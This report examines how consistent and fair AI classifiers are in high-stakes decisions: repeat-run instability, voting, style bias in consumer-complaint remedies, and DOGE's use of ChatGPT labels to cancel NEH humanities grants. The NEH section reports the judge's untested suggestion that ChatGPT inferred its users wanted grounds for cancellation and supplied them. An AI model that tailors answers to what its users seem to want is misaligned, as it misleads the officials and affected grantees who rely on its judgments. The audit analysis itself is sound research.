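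At temperature 0, rounding puts a decision at risk only when P(yes) is close to the threshold, wherever the operator has set it. If P(yes) moves from 0.30 to 0.33, the answer is still No, so not every decision between 0.2 and 0.8 is unstable. Above temperature 0, rounding has a tiny effect on one-word answers, although Fu and colleagues expect it to matter a good deal there too. Moving P(yes) from 0.55 to 0.57 changes the rate of disagreement from 49.5% to 49.0%. Rounding can affect longer answers more, because a different word early on can change everything after it.

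*Numerical Instability and Chaos* maps a model's behaviour around an almost exact tie between two possible next tokens. The researchers took the prompt "The capital of France is" and adjusted the model's internal representation of it until the two tokens had nearly equal logits. They then moved around that point in steps of one ten-billionth. About 16% of neighbouring grid cells differed in which token ranked first, and these differences were scattered across the map. In a related test, 64-bit arithmetic shifted the instability to smaller scales without removing it. But the researchers built this tie artificially, and no edit to a real text is as small as their steps. On ordinary test prompts, similarly tiny changes left the average margin above 0.5. The map therefore doesn't show how many real complaints are near a tie.

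Providers can fix the order of the additions. *GYROval* describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab sent one request 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a large open model and got 80 different texts. With software that does the same arithmetic at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. Fixing the order reduces a server's throughput by about a third, and hosted services do not guarantee it. The customer at 0.505 would then get the same answer every time, but the case would still be just as close.

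### A majority of three

A remedy that takes less compute is to run the model three times and use the majority answer. If each run gives Yes with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is Yes with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| P(yes) in one run | Two single runs disagree | Majority of three is Yes | Two majorities disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 49.5% | 57.5% | 48.9% |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 84.4% | 26.4% |
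| 0.95 | 9.5% | 99.3% | 1.4% |

Voting works well for the customer at 0.95 but barely helps for the one at 0.55, where a 95% chance of a Yes majority would take about 270 runs. That is a lot of computation for a one-word answer that a single run at temperature 0 would usually have given.

The vote can also make a near tie look like a clear case. When the probability of "Yes" is 0.55, three runs all give the same answer 26% of the time, and a record that says only "Yes, by majority" doesn't distinguish a near tie from a clear case. An operator that uses voting should record the vote count, and preferably the probabilities.

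In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. It took 3 runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the less stable half of the tasks, it took 15 runs to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%. Yagubyan calls the mismatches "incorrect" outcomes, but they are judged against the judge's own majority, which can be wrong every time.

### Pinned versions and decision models

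*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) always shows the reference answer first, which avoids the problem of shuffled answers. Four judges each made 5,000 comparisons ten times at temperature 0 through Google's cloud platform, and the reported version of each judge stayed constant. The flip rate here is the share of pairs of repeats that disagree, so it isn't directly comparable with Yagubyan's. It was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a second set of comparisons, Sonnet 4.5 reached 9.7%.

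Gemini's figure combines many steady verdicts with a few very unsteady ones. It changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the comparisons, and on those, pairs of runs disagreed about 40% of the time. At least two of the ten runs dissented on 74% of the unsteady comparisons, so most of these were not single slips.

The gap between Haiku and the others may be smaller than it looks. Ayyagari did not disable caching, in which a server stores an answer and sends it again, and caching may have hidden more variation for some judges than for others. The judges also wrote an explanation before each verdict, so a rounding difference that changed an early word could also have changed the rest of the explanation. Even so, every candidate model kept the same overall win or loss against the reference in all ten runs. Errors largely average out over hundreds of verdicts, but this does not help a bank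 customer who receives only one.

Decision models don't write an explanation, which gives small differences one less way to grow. Subramanian sent 50 requests twice to each of five hosted decision models. Four made the same choice both times on every request. The fifth, d1-ultra, did so in 96% of the 47 pairs that went through. This is encouraging, but the test was small. Even if a model changed none of its choices in 50 pairs, its true rate of changed choices could be as high as about 6%.

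The probabilities varied more than the choices. Jev's probabilities changed by 0.014 on average and by 0.07 at most, and d1-ultra's changed by up to 0.111. If the bank pays a refund only when the probability is at least 0.60, a drop of 0.07, from 0.62 to 0.55, would mean the customer gets no refund. One of the five models, pplx-decider, returned exactly the same probabilities both times, so this variation is not inherent to decision models.

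### Questions to the Prime Minister

The test closest to everyday administrative work comes from *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services* (Yorke, November 2026), in which GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. Five unchanged runs at temperature 0 differed from one another on an average of 2.78% of labels, and 65 questions (5.42%) changed topic at least once. The two largest topics stayed in the same order in all five runs. This variation would matter less to a department that only wants to know what Parliament talks about than to one that uses the label to decide a claim.

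Yorke also tested a common safeguard, sending uncertain items to a person. The rule flagged any output with a score below 0.99. With the standard prompt, it flagged 36.0% of outputs. Accuracy was 69.6% overall and 83.6% among the unflagged outputs, which implies about 45% among the flagged ones. The rule therefore caught many of the labels that differed from the human coding.

Yorke compared the flags with human labels, not with the results of the repeated runs, so it is unknown whether the flagging found the unstable classifications. The flags came from runs in April and the repeats from September, and the provider could have pointed the model name to a newer version in between.

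Such a rule probably would not work for a model that reasons first. When Yorke asked for step-by-step reasoning, the same rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, about 11 questions. If 65 questions were unstable under that prompt too, the rule would have missed at least 54 of them. Part of this failure could come from Yorke's software, which may have read the score at a token before the final answer. But even a score read at the final answer is usually close to 1 once the reasoning has reached an answer.

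A reviewer who sees only unstable items would also miss consistent errors. In all eight versions of the set-up, 191 questions got the same label, and that label differed from the human one.

### What to log and how often to repeat

For each decision, the operator should log the exact model version, the full prompt with the order of the options, the temperature, any reasoning budget, the threshold, the raw output and the score of every label. Such records are easily lost. Yorke's own study lost the raw outputs of its April experiment when a cloud environment was deleted, and labels and scores survive for only 8 of the experiment's 17 configurations.

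Official guidance doesn't specify how many repeats to run. Yorke found that a guide by the audit offices of the UK and other countries recommends running the same prompt several times, and that the EU's AI Act requires consistent performance from high-risk systems, but neither sets a measure of agreement. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Five runs will reveal most near ties, since an item with a P(yes) of 0.55 gives five identical answers only 7% of the time at temperature 1. They are less likely to reveal variation in an item with a P(yes) of 0.9, which gives five identical answers 59% of the time and ten identical answers 35% of the time. A sensible compromise is to run a sample of items five or ten times and then repeat those whose answers vary 20 to 50 times, much as Yagubyan suggests.

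For one-word answers, a single logged probability is more informative than five labels, and Fu and colleagues propose using it to estimate the risk from one run. Models that reason before answering need repeated runs. In either case, the auditor should disable caching and spread the runs over busy and quiet hours, because runs sent together may all be processed under the same server load.

An auditor often cannot reproduce one past decision exactly on a hosted service. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) proposes reproducing the distribution of answers instead. Suppose the bank refused a refund in March, and in June an auditor runs the same request 20 times on the same version. If 11 runs return Yes and 9 return No, the refusal came from a near tie. If all 20 return Yes, either the March answer was a rare draw or something has changed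 since, and the auditor may be able to tell which from the logged score.

Repeating a classification works only while the same model version is available. Google withdrew an older Gemini model from its platform during Ayyagari's study, which ended a planned comparison. A bank can expect to get the March answer again if it runs an open model on its own hardware, with fixed software and arithmetic that does not depend on batch size. If it rents a model instead, the logged score may be its only evidence of how close the decision was.

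## One consumer complaint in 36 writing styles

Running the same request twice shows how much a decision varies when the input stays the same. But customers also describe the same problem in different words, and their wording tends to vary with age, schooling and income. Priest used language models to rewrite real complaints in many styles, then checked how often the remedy changed and whether the changes favoured anyone.

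### How the audit worked

The complaints came from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, independently rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages (young or old), three places (urban, suburban or rural), two levels of education (high school or college) and three levels of socioeconomic status. The models were instructed to keep every fact, allegation and request, and to change only vocabulary, sentence structure and tone.

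Each GPT model then assigned a remedy to each of its own rewrites: no action, a non-monetary action, or money. Jev, the decision model, scored both sets of rewrites with the three remedies listed in each of their six possible orders. The two GPT models never judged the same rewrites, so a difference between their results may come from the rewrites as well as from how the models decide.

Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then pre-registered the hypotheses by committing them to a dated repository before generating any text for the main test. The main test used 72,000 rewrites of 1,000 new complaints, and Priest ran the frozen analysis on them once. These precautions matter because testing three models and four traits, with several ways of counting remedies, gives many chances to find a difference by luck.

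The rate at which individual payouts change and the breakdown of what causes the variation, both reported below, lack that protection because Priest added them after seeing the main results. Calculating the rate means counting disagreements, which leaves little room for picking a flattering method, but the breakdown leaves more.

### Small gaps between groups, frequent changes for individuals

Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people received slightly more generous remedies. For Jev, 9 of the 12 pre-registered comparisons held up, including all six that used its graded scores. The place a style suggested made no detectable difference.

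On the 1,000 new complaints, no gap in payout rates exceeded half a percentage point. The largest was in GPT-4o-mini, which awarded money to complaints in the college style 0.47 points more often than to those in the high-school style (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.83). Because GPT-4o-mini awarded money to only 8.6% of the rewrites, the high-school style received about 5% fewer payouts. When Priest pooled the new complaints with the exploratory ones, GPT-4o-mini's gap between high and low status reached 0.84 points, or 840 fewer payouts per 100,000 complaints in the low-status style.

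The differences in GPT-4o-mini's remedies across styles were associated mostly with vocabulary, grammar, politeness and organisation, and hardly at all with content. Asking the model about the writer would not have revealed these differences, because it labelled the writer "young" in 96% of the versions and "college" in 92%.

Individual decisions changed much more often than the group gaps suggest. If you pick two of the 36 versions of a complaint at random, GPT-5-mini will pay one and not the other 6.3% of the time. The figure is 3.8% for GPT-4o-mini and between 2.6% and 3.3% for Jev. On 22.9% of complaints, GPT-5-mini's decision about money differed for at least one of the 36 versions.

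The two results are compatible because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Suppose 1,000 customers each write the same complaint in a high-school style and a college style. If 21 of them get money only with the college style and 17 only with the high-school style, then the style changes 38 decisions, but the gap between the styles' average results is only 4 in 1,000.

Even 3.8% understates the problem for customers with a good case, because most complaints are far from winning money in any version. For GPT-4o-mini, the first version wins money and the second does not in about 1.9% of pairs. Dividing this by the 8.6% of versions that win money gives 22%, so when one version of a complaint wins money, there is about a 22% chance that another version would not. For GPT-5-mini, the chance is about 28%.

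Some of this is run-to-run variation rather than a response to wording. When GPT-4o-mini decided identical texts again, 2.8% of its remedies changed. That figure can't be subtracted from the 3.8% because it includes changes between no action and a non-monetary action. Priest gives no repeat figure for GPT-5-mini. The customer loses the money whether the cause is wording or chance, but the bank needs to know which it is before it can fix the problem.

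### What moved Jev's scores

Priest measured several sources of variation separately for Jev, using total-variation distance, which is the amount of probability that moves from some options to others. If Jev gives the three remedies probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for one text and 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 for another, the distance is 0.05.

| What differed between two scorings | Average distance |
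|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.021 |
| The order of the remedies (reversed) | 0.058 |
| The rewriter, with the same style | 0.091 |
| The rewriter and the style | 0.092 |

Changing the words moved the scores a good deal. It hardly mattered whether the new words also imitated a different sort of person.

These average distances can hide a small effect in a consistent direction, so Priest also analysed the variance. Each complaint has 432 scores for the probability of money, one for each combination of 36 styles, two rewriters and six option orders. The analysis divides the variation around each complaint's average according to the factors that go with it. For example, it attributes part of the variation to the rewriter if GPT-5-mini's versions score higher in every style, and part to the style if the "old, rural, college, low-status" version scores higher whichever model wrote it.

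By this accounting, the choice of rewriter explains 47% of the scatter. Features specific to a rewriter's individual versions, mostly their exact wording, explain another 39%. Option order and random noise explain 12%, and style explains 1.6%.

The 1.6% is a share of the variance in Jev's scores, not its payouts, and nobody did the same calculation for the GPT models. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical style effect is about 13% of the typical scatter (the square root of 0.016). The figure includes only effects that appeared with both rewriters. If Jev reacted to GPT-5-mini's idea of a low-status writer but not to GPT-4o-mini's, that reaction would be part of the 39%. Nearly half of the scatter exists only because Priest used two rewriters. Without that part, the share for style would still be only about 3%.

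### Changing the facts on purpose

Small style gaps are reassuring only if the model responds to the facts. Priest tested this on 200 complaints. One edit strengthened the complaint by adding a specific bank error, a dollar loss and a document proving it. Another weakened the complaint by presenting the problem as the customer's own mistake or as something the customer had agreed to. GPT-4o-mini's payout rate differed by 91.5 percentage points between the strengthened and weakened complaints. Measured in tiers, the difference was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini.

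These multiples show that the models didn't ignore the complaints, but they don't show much more. A documented bank error is about as strong an edit as anyone could make. A subtler edit, multiplying every dollar amount by ten, raised the GPT models' payout rates by only 6 to 12 points. The figure of 387 is also high largely because its denominator, GPT-5-mini's largest style gap, was only about 0.003 of a tier. A bank that looked only at group gaps and fact edits would have rated GPT-5-mini the best of the three, even though its payouts changed most often between versions.

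### Did the rewrites keep the facts?

The audit depends on the rewrites changing only the style. To check this, Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare 40 original complaints with GPT-4o-mini's 36 rewrites of each. Claude flagged 3.3% of the rewrites for a factual change that could reasonably affect the remedy, and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. Most flags concerned amounts, responsibility, certainty, or an event that the rewrite had added, dropped or altered.

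Both checkers caught nearly all of the deliberate fact edits, but they seldom flagged the same ordinary rewrites. At least one checker flagged 13.2% of these rewrites, and both flagged only 1.8%. The true rate of factual changes is unknown because the checkers disagreed and Priest did not have people check the flags.

If 13.2% of rewrites contain a changed fact, about a quarter of all pairs include at least one such rewrite, which is more than enough to account for every difference in payouts. Priest removed every flagged rewrite and every rewrite with a changed dollar amount, then counted again. GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on these complaints fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%, and Jev's from 3.3% to 3.0%.

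So the fact changes that the checkers found explain little of GPT-4o-mini's instability. The evidence for Jev is weaker, because its confidence interval includes a reduction of almost half. Changes that neither checker noticed also remain in the data. The phrase "Same Facts" in Priest's title is accurate for most of the rewrites, but not all.

### Smoother scores, similar decisions

Jev's graded scores varied less between versions than its labels did. Using the scores would not necessarily make refunds fairer to individuals, because any payout rule has a threshold, and a small difference in score near it can decide whether someone gets a refund.

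To compare the systems fairly, Priest set Jev's threshold so that Jev paid out as often as the GPT model on the same texts. Otherwise, the system that paid out less often would tend to look more stable. The last column below is half the disagreement rate divided by the payout rate, as in the 22% calculation above.

| Rewrites by | Decision rule | Versions paid | Two versions disagree | Chance that another version of a paid complaint goes unpaid |
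|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini's label | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jev's top answer | 6.6% | 2.5% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jev, matched threshold | 8.6% | 3.3% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini's label | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| GPT-5-mini | Jev's top answer | 7.9% | 1.7% | 11% |
| GPT-5-mini | Jev, matched threshold | 11.4% | 2.6% | 11% |

On GPT-4o-mini's rewrites, chance could explain the difference between 3.3% and 3.8%. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six option orders lowered its rate only to 3.2%. Jev's top answer had a lower rate of 2.5%, but it also paid fewer people, and customers who had won money were no less likely to lose it when their complaint was rewritten.

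Jev was clearly more stable than GPT-5-mini on the other set of rewrites, so the choice of model can matter. The graded score doesn't seem to be the reason, because Jev's top answer was just as stable on those rewrites. Jev also responded less to the facts than GPT-4o-mini did. With the matched threshold, Jev's payout rate differed by 77 points between strengthened and weakened complaints, compared with 91.5 for GPT-4o-mini.

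Turning scores into decisions can also enlarge a group difference. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) asked decision models to guess who had written a child's phrase that gave no clue to gender. Cloudflare's clef-flash put the probability of "girl" rather than "boy" at 0.59 on average, but when its top answer was one of the two, it was "girl" 89% of the time. When only the top answer counts, a slight but consistent preference determines nearly every decision. Acting only on confident answers did not reliably help. On ambiguous questions about gender, 76% of the people IBM's granite-switch named fitted the stereotype, and the share was 85% among answers that passed a commonly recommended confidence cut-off.

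Scores can also change a lot without changing the decision. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, described the same outcomes to Jev as gains and then as losses. In a classic version of this test, the loss wording raised the average probability of the risky option by 34 points, but Jev switched to that option in only 3% of responses. An operator using a lower threshold would have seen many more switches, so an auditor has to apply the operator's decision rule.

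### Rewriting everything into one style

If writing style causes the group gaps, removing it should close them. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 18,000 of the versions in plain, neutral, polite English before the decision. GPT-4o-mini's education gap, measured in tiers, shrank by 94% and its status gap by 87%, while the fact edits kept nearly all of their effect. The gaps in payouts shrank less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for status.

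After the rewriting, Jev's age and education gaps reversed, from slightly favouring the older and college styles to favouring the younger and high-school styles by almost as much. The standard texts kept part of the original difference in vocabulary, which may explain why gaps remained, but not why they reversed. A bank that tested the remedy on GPT-4o-mini and then used it to preprocess complaints for Jev would have reversed these biases instead of removing them.

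Standardising did not make individual decisions noticeably more stable. A model that standardises 36 versions of a complaint produces 36 new paraphrases, and any of them can fall on the other side of a threshold. Priest also tried taking a majority vote across three standard styles. Disagreement over payouts fell from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev, a small improvement for three times as many decisions.

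The rewriting also carries risks. At least one of the two checkers flagged a material factual change in 6.5% of the standardised texts. The texts were also less emotional, which could hide the customer distress that some regulators expect firms to notice. Priest recommends keeping the original complaint for the record and for human review.

### How an audit's format affects its result

The way an audit asks its questions can also produce differences. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for financial aid under names that suggested the applicant's race. The models slightly favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but placed Asian applicants slightly below white ones when they ranked requests side by side. Most models split $10,000 equally among requests that differed only in the name. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121 when the requests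 also told different stories, which made the comparison less obvious.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five newer models. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, but the order of the candidates had a detectable effect. Being listed first of four improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic effect.

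The difference between those two figures could be due to chance, so the experiment does not prove that position matters more than race or gender, only that it can matter at least as much as what the auditor is trying to measure. Vohra and Ravikiran rotated the order, which kept position from distorting their comparisons. In an audit that always listed the white applicant first, the advantage of being listed first would have looked like a racial preference.

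Their result doesn't fully refute Lukk's either, because they allowed the models to give equal ranks, and a model that has to break a tie between identical applications may do so by position or name.

With yes-or-no questions, the format can determine the whole result. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, showed models two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, always identified the stereotypical sentence when it came first, but only 0.5% of the time when it came second, because it said yes to almost everything. An audit that used only one order would have found either perfect recognition of stereotypes or almost none. On multiple-choice questions, swapping two options changed between 0% and 72.6% of answers, depending on the model and the topic. Swapping changed at most 2.1% of Jev's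 answers, so a test of Jev alone would have missed the problem.

### What a defensible audit includes

Every audit needs repeated runs under the same conditions as the test. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol score CVs and shortlist the top five for each job. Adding a name or a demographic label to a shortlisted CV pushed it off the list in 3.7% to 14.8% of cases, while rerunning the model on unchanged CVs altered 18.3% of the shortlist. But the rerun rescored every CV, while the demographic test rescored only one and held the others fixed. Rescoring every CV gives the shortlist more ways to change, so there could be a real demographic effect even though the test's rates were below 18.3%. The right baseline would have been to rescore a single unchanged CV.

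The auditor should also plant a bias of known size and check whether the method detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 in their triage rankings and recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, they recovered 0.08, but the interval included zero. Their method would probably detect a large bias but could easily miss a small one, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a small bias.

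The cases assigned to each group must also be equally strong. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, a scheduling error gave Black names weaker job applications than white names. With one wording of the question, Black names received an average rating of 3.01 and white names 3.43, a gap of 0.32 standard deviations. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

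Signalling a group in only one way is not enough, because different cues can lead to different conclusions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several cues, including dialect and explicit statements, and found that for race, a single cue pointed in a different direction from the majority in 32.4% of cases. This limits Priest's audit too, since its styles are two language models' impressions of the way old or poor people write, and it did not test race, dialect or English as a second language.

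For a complaints system, the auditor would fix the hypotheses and the payout rule beforehand, rotate the order of the options, and edit the facts as well as the style. People should check a sample of the rewrites. The report should give the gap between groups and the rate at which individual decisions change separately, and the auditor should rerun the whole test after any attempted fix. The test also needs a set of complaints with known correct remedies. Priest had no such set, so the audit cannot show which of two conflicting versions got the right answer, or whether 8.6% was the right share of complaints to pay.

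## ChatGPT's yes-or-no labels in the cancellation of US humanities grants

Priest's models decided complaints only as an experiment, so no customer gained or lost money. In the spring of 2025, two US government employees used ChatGPT's yes-or-no answers to help select humanities grants for cancellation. A lawsuit made the prompt, inputs and answers public, and led to a judgment on who is responsible for a chatbot's classification.

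### From a staff review to ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, museums, archives and public programmes. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each active grant awarded since January 2021 as low, medium, high or "not applicable" for its connection with DEI and two other targets, environmental justice and "gender ideology".

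In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, took over the review. Neither had managed grants or assessed humanities projects before. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed what they did from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Fox used ChatGPT to look for DEI among the grants the staff had rated "not applicable". He simply marked as DEI all the grants the staff had flagged, according to the list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs.

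The same list gives the full prompt, which began with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The prompt then told ChatGPT to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters", to begin with "Yes." or "No.", and to add a brief explanation. The last sentence told it not to use the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

Fox submitted 1,162 grant descriptions, which fill rows 2 to 1163 of the spreadsheet. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, miscounts them as 1,163 and reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057, or 91%. McMahon gives 1,057 as the number of grants that DOGE marked as DEI and terminated, which may include grants that the staff had flagged. If so, ChatGPT flagged less than 91% of the descriptions.

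Fox pasted ChatGPT's explanations into the cancellation lists under the heading "DEI Rationale". Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, received the lists without learning where the rationales came from. He asked DOGE to spare the projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Between 1 and 3 April, DOGE sent termination notices under McDonald's name. The standard letter cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda, so grantees could not tell from it that ChatGPT had been involved.

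Cavanaugh testified that no DEI-related grant could be on the list of grants to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT ruled out a reprieve. But most grants not marked as DEI were cancelled too. The cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, of which 1,057 were marked as DEI, and DOGE spared only about 40 others. So about 420 of the roughly 460 unmarked grants, or 91%, lost their funding. For most grantees, a different answer from ChatGPT would probably have changed only the recorded reason for the cancellation.

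### An undefined term and the words "at all"

The prompt left ChatGPT to decide what counted as DEI. Fox did not define the term and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. It could cover a staff training programme, a preference in choosing whom to fund, or any project about a minority. A history of Chinese railway workers would be DEI only in the last sense.

The words "at all" then lowered the threshold for a yes. Trump's order targeted DEI programmes and grantees paid to "provide or advance" them, and NEH staff had rated how far each grant promoted DEI. A history of segregation relates to DEI in some sense without promoting it, so Fox had asked a broader question than the policy required. Some labels that look absurd may be defensible answers to that question, because even a faint connection makes yes correct.

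Faint connections were easy to find in these texts. The law that created the NEH directs it to support work on minority, rural and tribal communities and to give "particular regard" to people and institutions that have "traditionally been underrepresented", so applicants had good reason to mention access and inclusion whatever their project was about. ChatGPT was given only the short description in a spreadsheet, and Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the applications either. A passing phrase about new audiences counts for more in a few sentences than in a full application with a work plan and budget.

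Another cause, McMahon suggested, may be that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted grounds for cancellation, and supplied them. This is possible, but nobody tested it in court. The question was neutral in form, and ChatGPT did answer no for some grants. Running the descriptions again without "at all", and then with a definition of DEI, would show how many labels depended on the wording. Writing a definition precise enough for this test is a substantial task.

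Fox asked for the label first and the explanation second. Unless his version of ChatGPT reasoned before replying, it had already written "Yes" when it began to explain, so the explanation could not have influenced the label.

### Four labels beside their descriptions

| Project | From the description | Label | From ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New heating and cooling system, High Point Museum, North Carolina | "a better preservation environment for the varied collections it houses" | Yes | "providing greater access to diverse audiences" |
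| Anthology of Holocaust fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union | How to testify, remember victims and live on after destruction | Yes | "highlighting themes of witnessing, memory, and resilience" |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Recognising "their service and contributions to America" | Yes | "in line with the principles of DEI" |
| War literature for veterans, serving military and the public in West Texas | Reading groups on Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan | No | "focuses on veterans" |

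The museum's label relies on a stretched reading, in which ChatGPT seems to have turned a remark about looking after objects into one about the people who visit them. The passages that Rogelberg quotes describe varied collections and new equipment that would help keep them accessible, but they don't mention diverse audiences.

Rogelberg found 11 grants for heating and cooling equipment among the descriptions, and ChatGPT flagged only two, High Point's and one for the Shelburne Museum in Vermont. ChatGPT's reason for flagging the Shelburne grant was that it addressed "environmental sustainability", which hardly fits any definition of DEI. The nine other projects may have got a no because their descriptions lacked some phrase, or the two flagged ones may have been borderline cases that happened to come out as yes. An auditor could find out by running all 11 descriptions through ChatGPT many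 times, then deleting the sentence about access from High Point's description and adding it to one of the others. High Point had already started work when DOGE cancelled its $349,000 grant, and it recovered about 70% of the money under the grant's termination clause.

The reason given for the anthology summarises the description accurately but doesn't explain how Jewish writers and remembrance relate to DEI. Without a definition of DEI, readers can't tell whether the connection is valid. Fox supplied one when lawyers asked him about a similar project, a documentary on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. He testified that it was "inherently related to DEI" because it concerned marginalised female voices. Fox also defended the label on a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, but McDonald, another official in the same process,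 testified that he disagreed with it.

The two veterans' projects come closest to a controlled comparison. McMahon concluded that the only difference that mattered was the veterans' ethnicity. The pair is only suggestive evidence about ChatGPT, because one project examined veterans' own experiences and the other had people read war literature. Deleting "Chinese American" from the first description and submitting it to ChatGPT again would be a cleaner test. McMahon had stronger evidence about Fox, who said that the Colfax film was DEI because "It's focused on a singular race."

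### What outsiders could check

The government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete, and about 3,700 more documents followed. ACLS published a selection in March 2026, including the spreadsheet with a description, a label and a reason for each grant. Anyone can now count the labels, compare similar projects as Rogelberg did, or give the same texts to a current model.

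Neither the judgment nor the exhibit list states which version of ChatGPT Fox used, what settings it had, or whether he sent each description in a new conversation. If he sent many in one conversation, earlier answers could have influenced later ones.

Some answers do not fit the published prompt. The museum's answer is about 155 characters long, over the limit of 120. ChatGPT's reason for flagging a history of the plastics industry begins "This description", and its reason for clearing the West Texas project begins "This initiative", although the prompt banned both phrases. Several answers end with the tag "#DEI", which the prompt did not request. ChatGPT may have ignored its instructions, or Fox may have changed them partway through. McMahon quotes the prompt without its last sentence, which fits either explanation. An auditor therefore cannot assume that one prompt produced all the labels.

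The published material also contains no scores or repeated runs, so nobody can tell which labels were near ties. If labels changed at the rate Yorke found for questions to the Prime Minister, about 60 grants would have changed label at least once in five runs. This is only a rough guess because the two tasks are so different.

There is also no gold set. The staff ratings come closest, but the staff judged whether a grant promoted DEI, while ChatGPT judged whether it related to DEI at all. Treating the ratings as correct answers would make every yes for a grant rated "not applicable" a mistake, even though the staff and ChatGPT could disagree on hundreds of grants and both be right.

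### The judgment of 7 May 2026

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial, for three reasons. Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants, so it had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal authority. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because they penalised private speakers for views associated with DEI and for a perceived link to the Biden administration. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as criteria. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds. The order did not require immediate payment.

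On these grounds, the cancellations would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had identified DEI perfectly. McMahon listed many strange labels, including those for a whaling museum and an edition of Roman laws, but wrote that it did not matter whether a label was correct once it had marked a grant for termination. The judgment therefore offers little guidance on how accurate a government classifier must be or how an agency should test one.

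By McMahon's account, the government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint, and that Fox had used the tool only to bring out context and inform the rationales. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant he had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's answer. McMahon wrote that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

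The government's argument is partly right, since nobody at DOGE had decided beforehand that a museum's heating system counts as DEI. But Fox chose to ask an undefined question and act on whatever answers ChatGPT gave. An operator who lets a model set a threshold has made a decision about it, even without knowing where it will fall. The same reasoning applies to a bank that lets its model decide what counts as a "substantial" loss, though the bank would answer under different law because these constitutional limits bind the government. A district court's ruling also does not bind other courts.

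In its wider defence, which did not rest on ChatGPT, the government argued that a new administration may change spending priorities, that the state need not subsidise every kind of speech, and that McDonald had made the final decision. It accepted that it had cancelled grants for their perceived relation to DEI, because the President had ordered it to. McMahon agreed that an administration can set lawful priorities for future grants, but did not agree that it can take back existing grants because of the views they express.

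The government also argued that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the United States. This may be its best argument for an appeal. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court suspended lower-court rulings against grant terminations, partly for this reason. McMahon found this case different because the humanities plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and did not ask for payment.

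*Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reported the day after the ruling that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), a First Amendment Encyclopedia entry dated 30 June, mentions no government appeal and reports that the NEH has begun restoring the grants. The plaintiffs' separate appeal, described in ACLS's (2026) statement on the ruling, concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

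### Veterans Affairs contracts marked "munchable"

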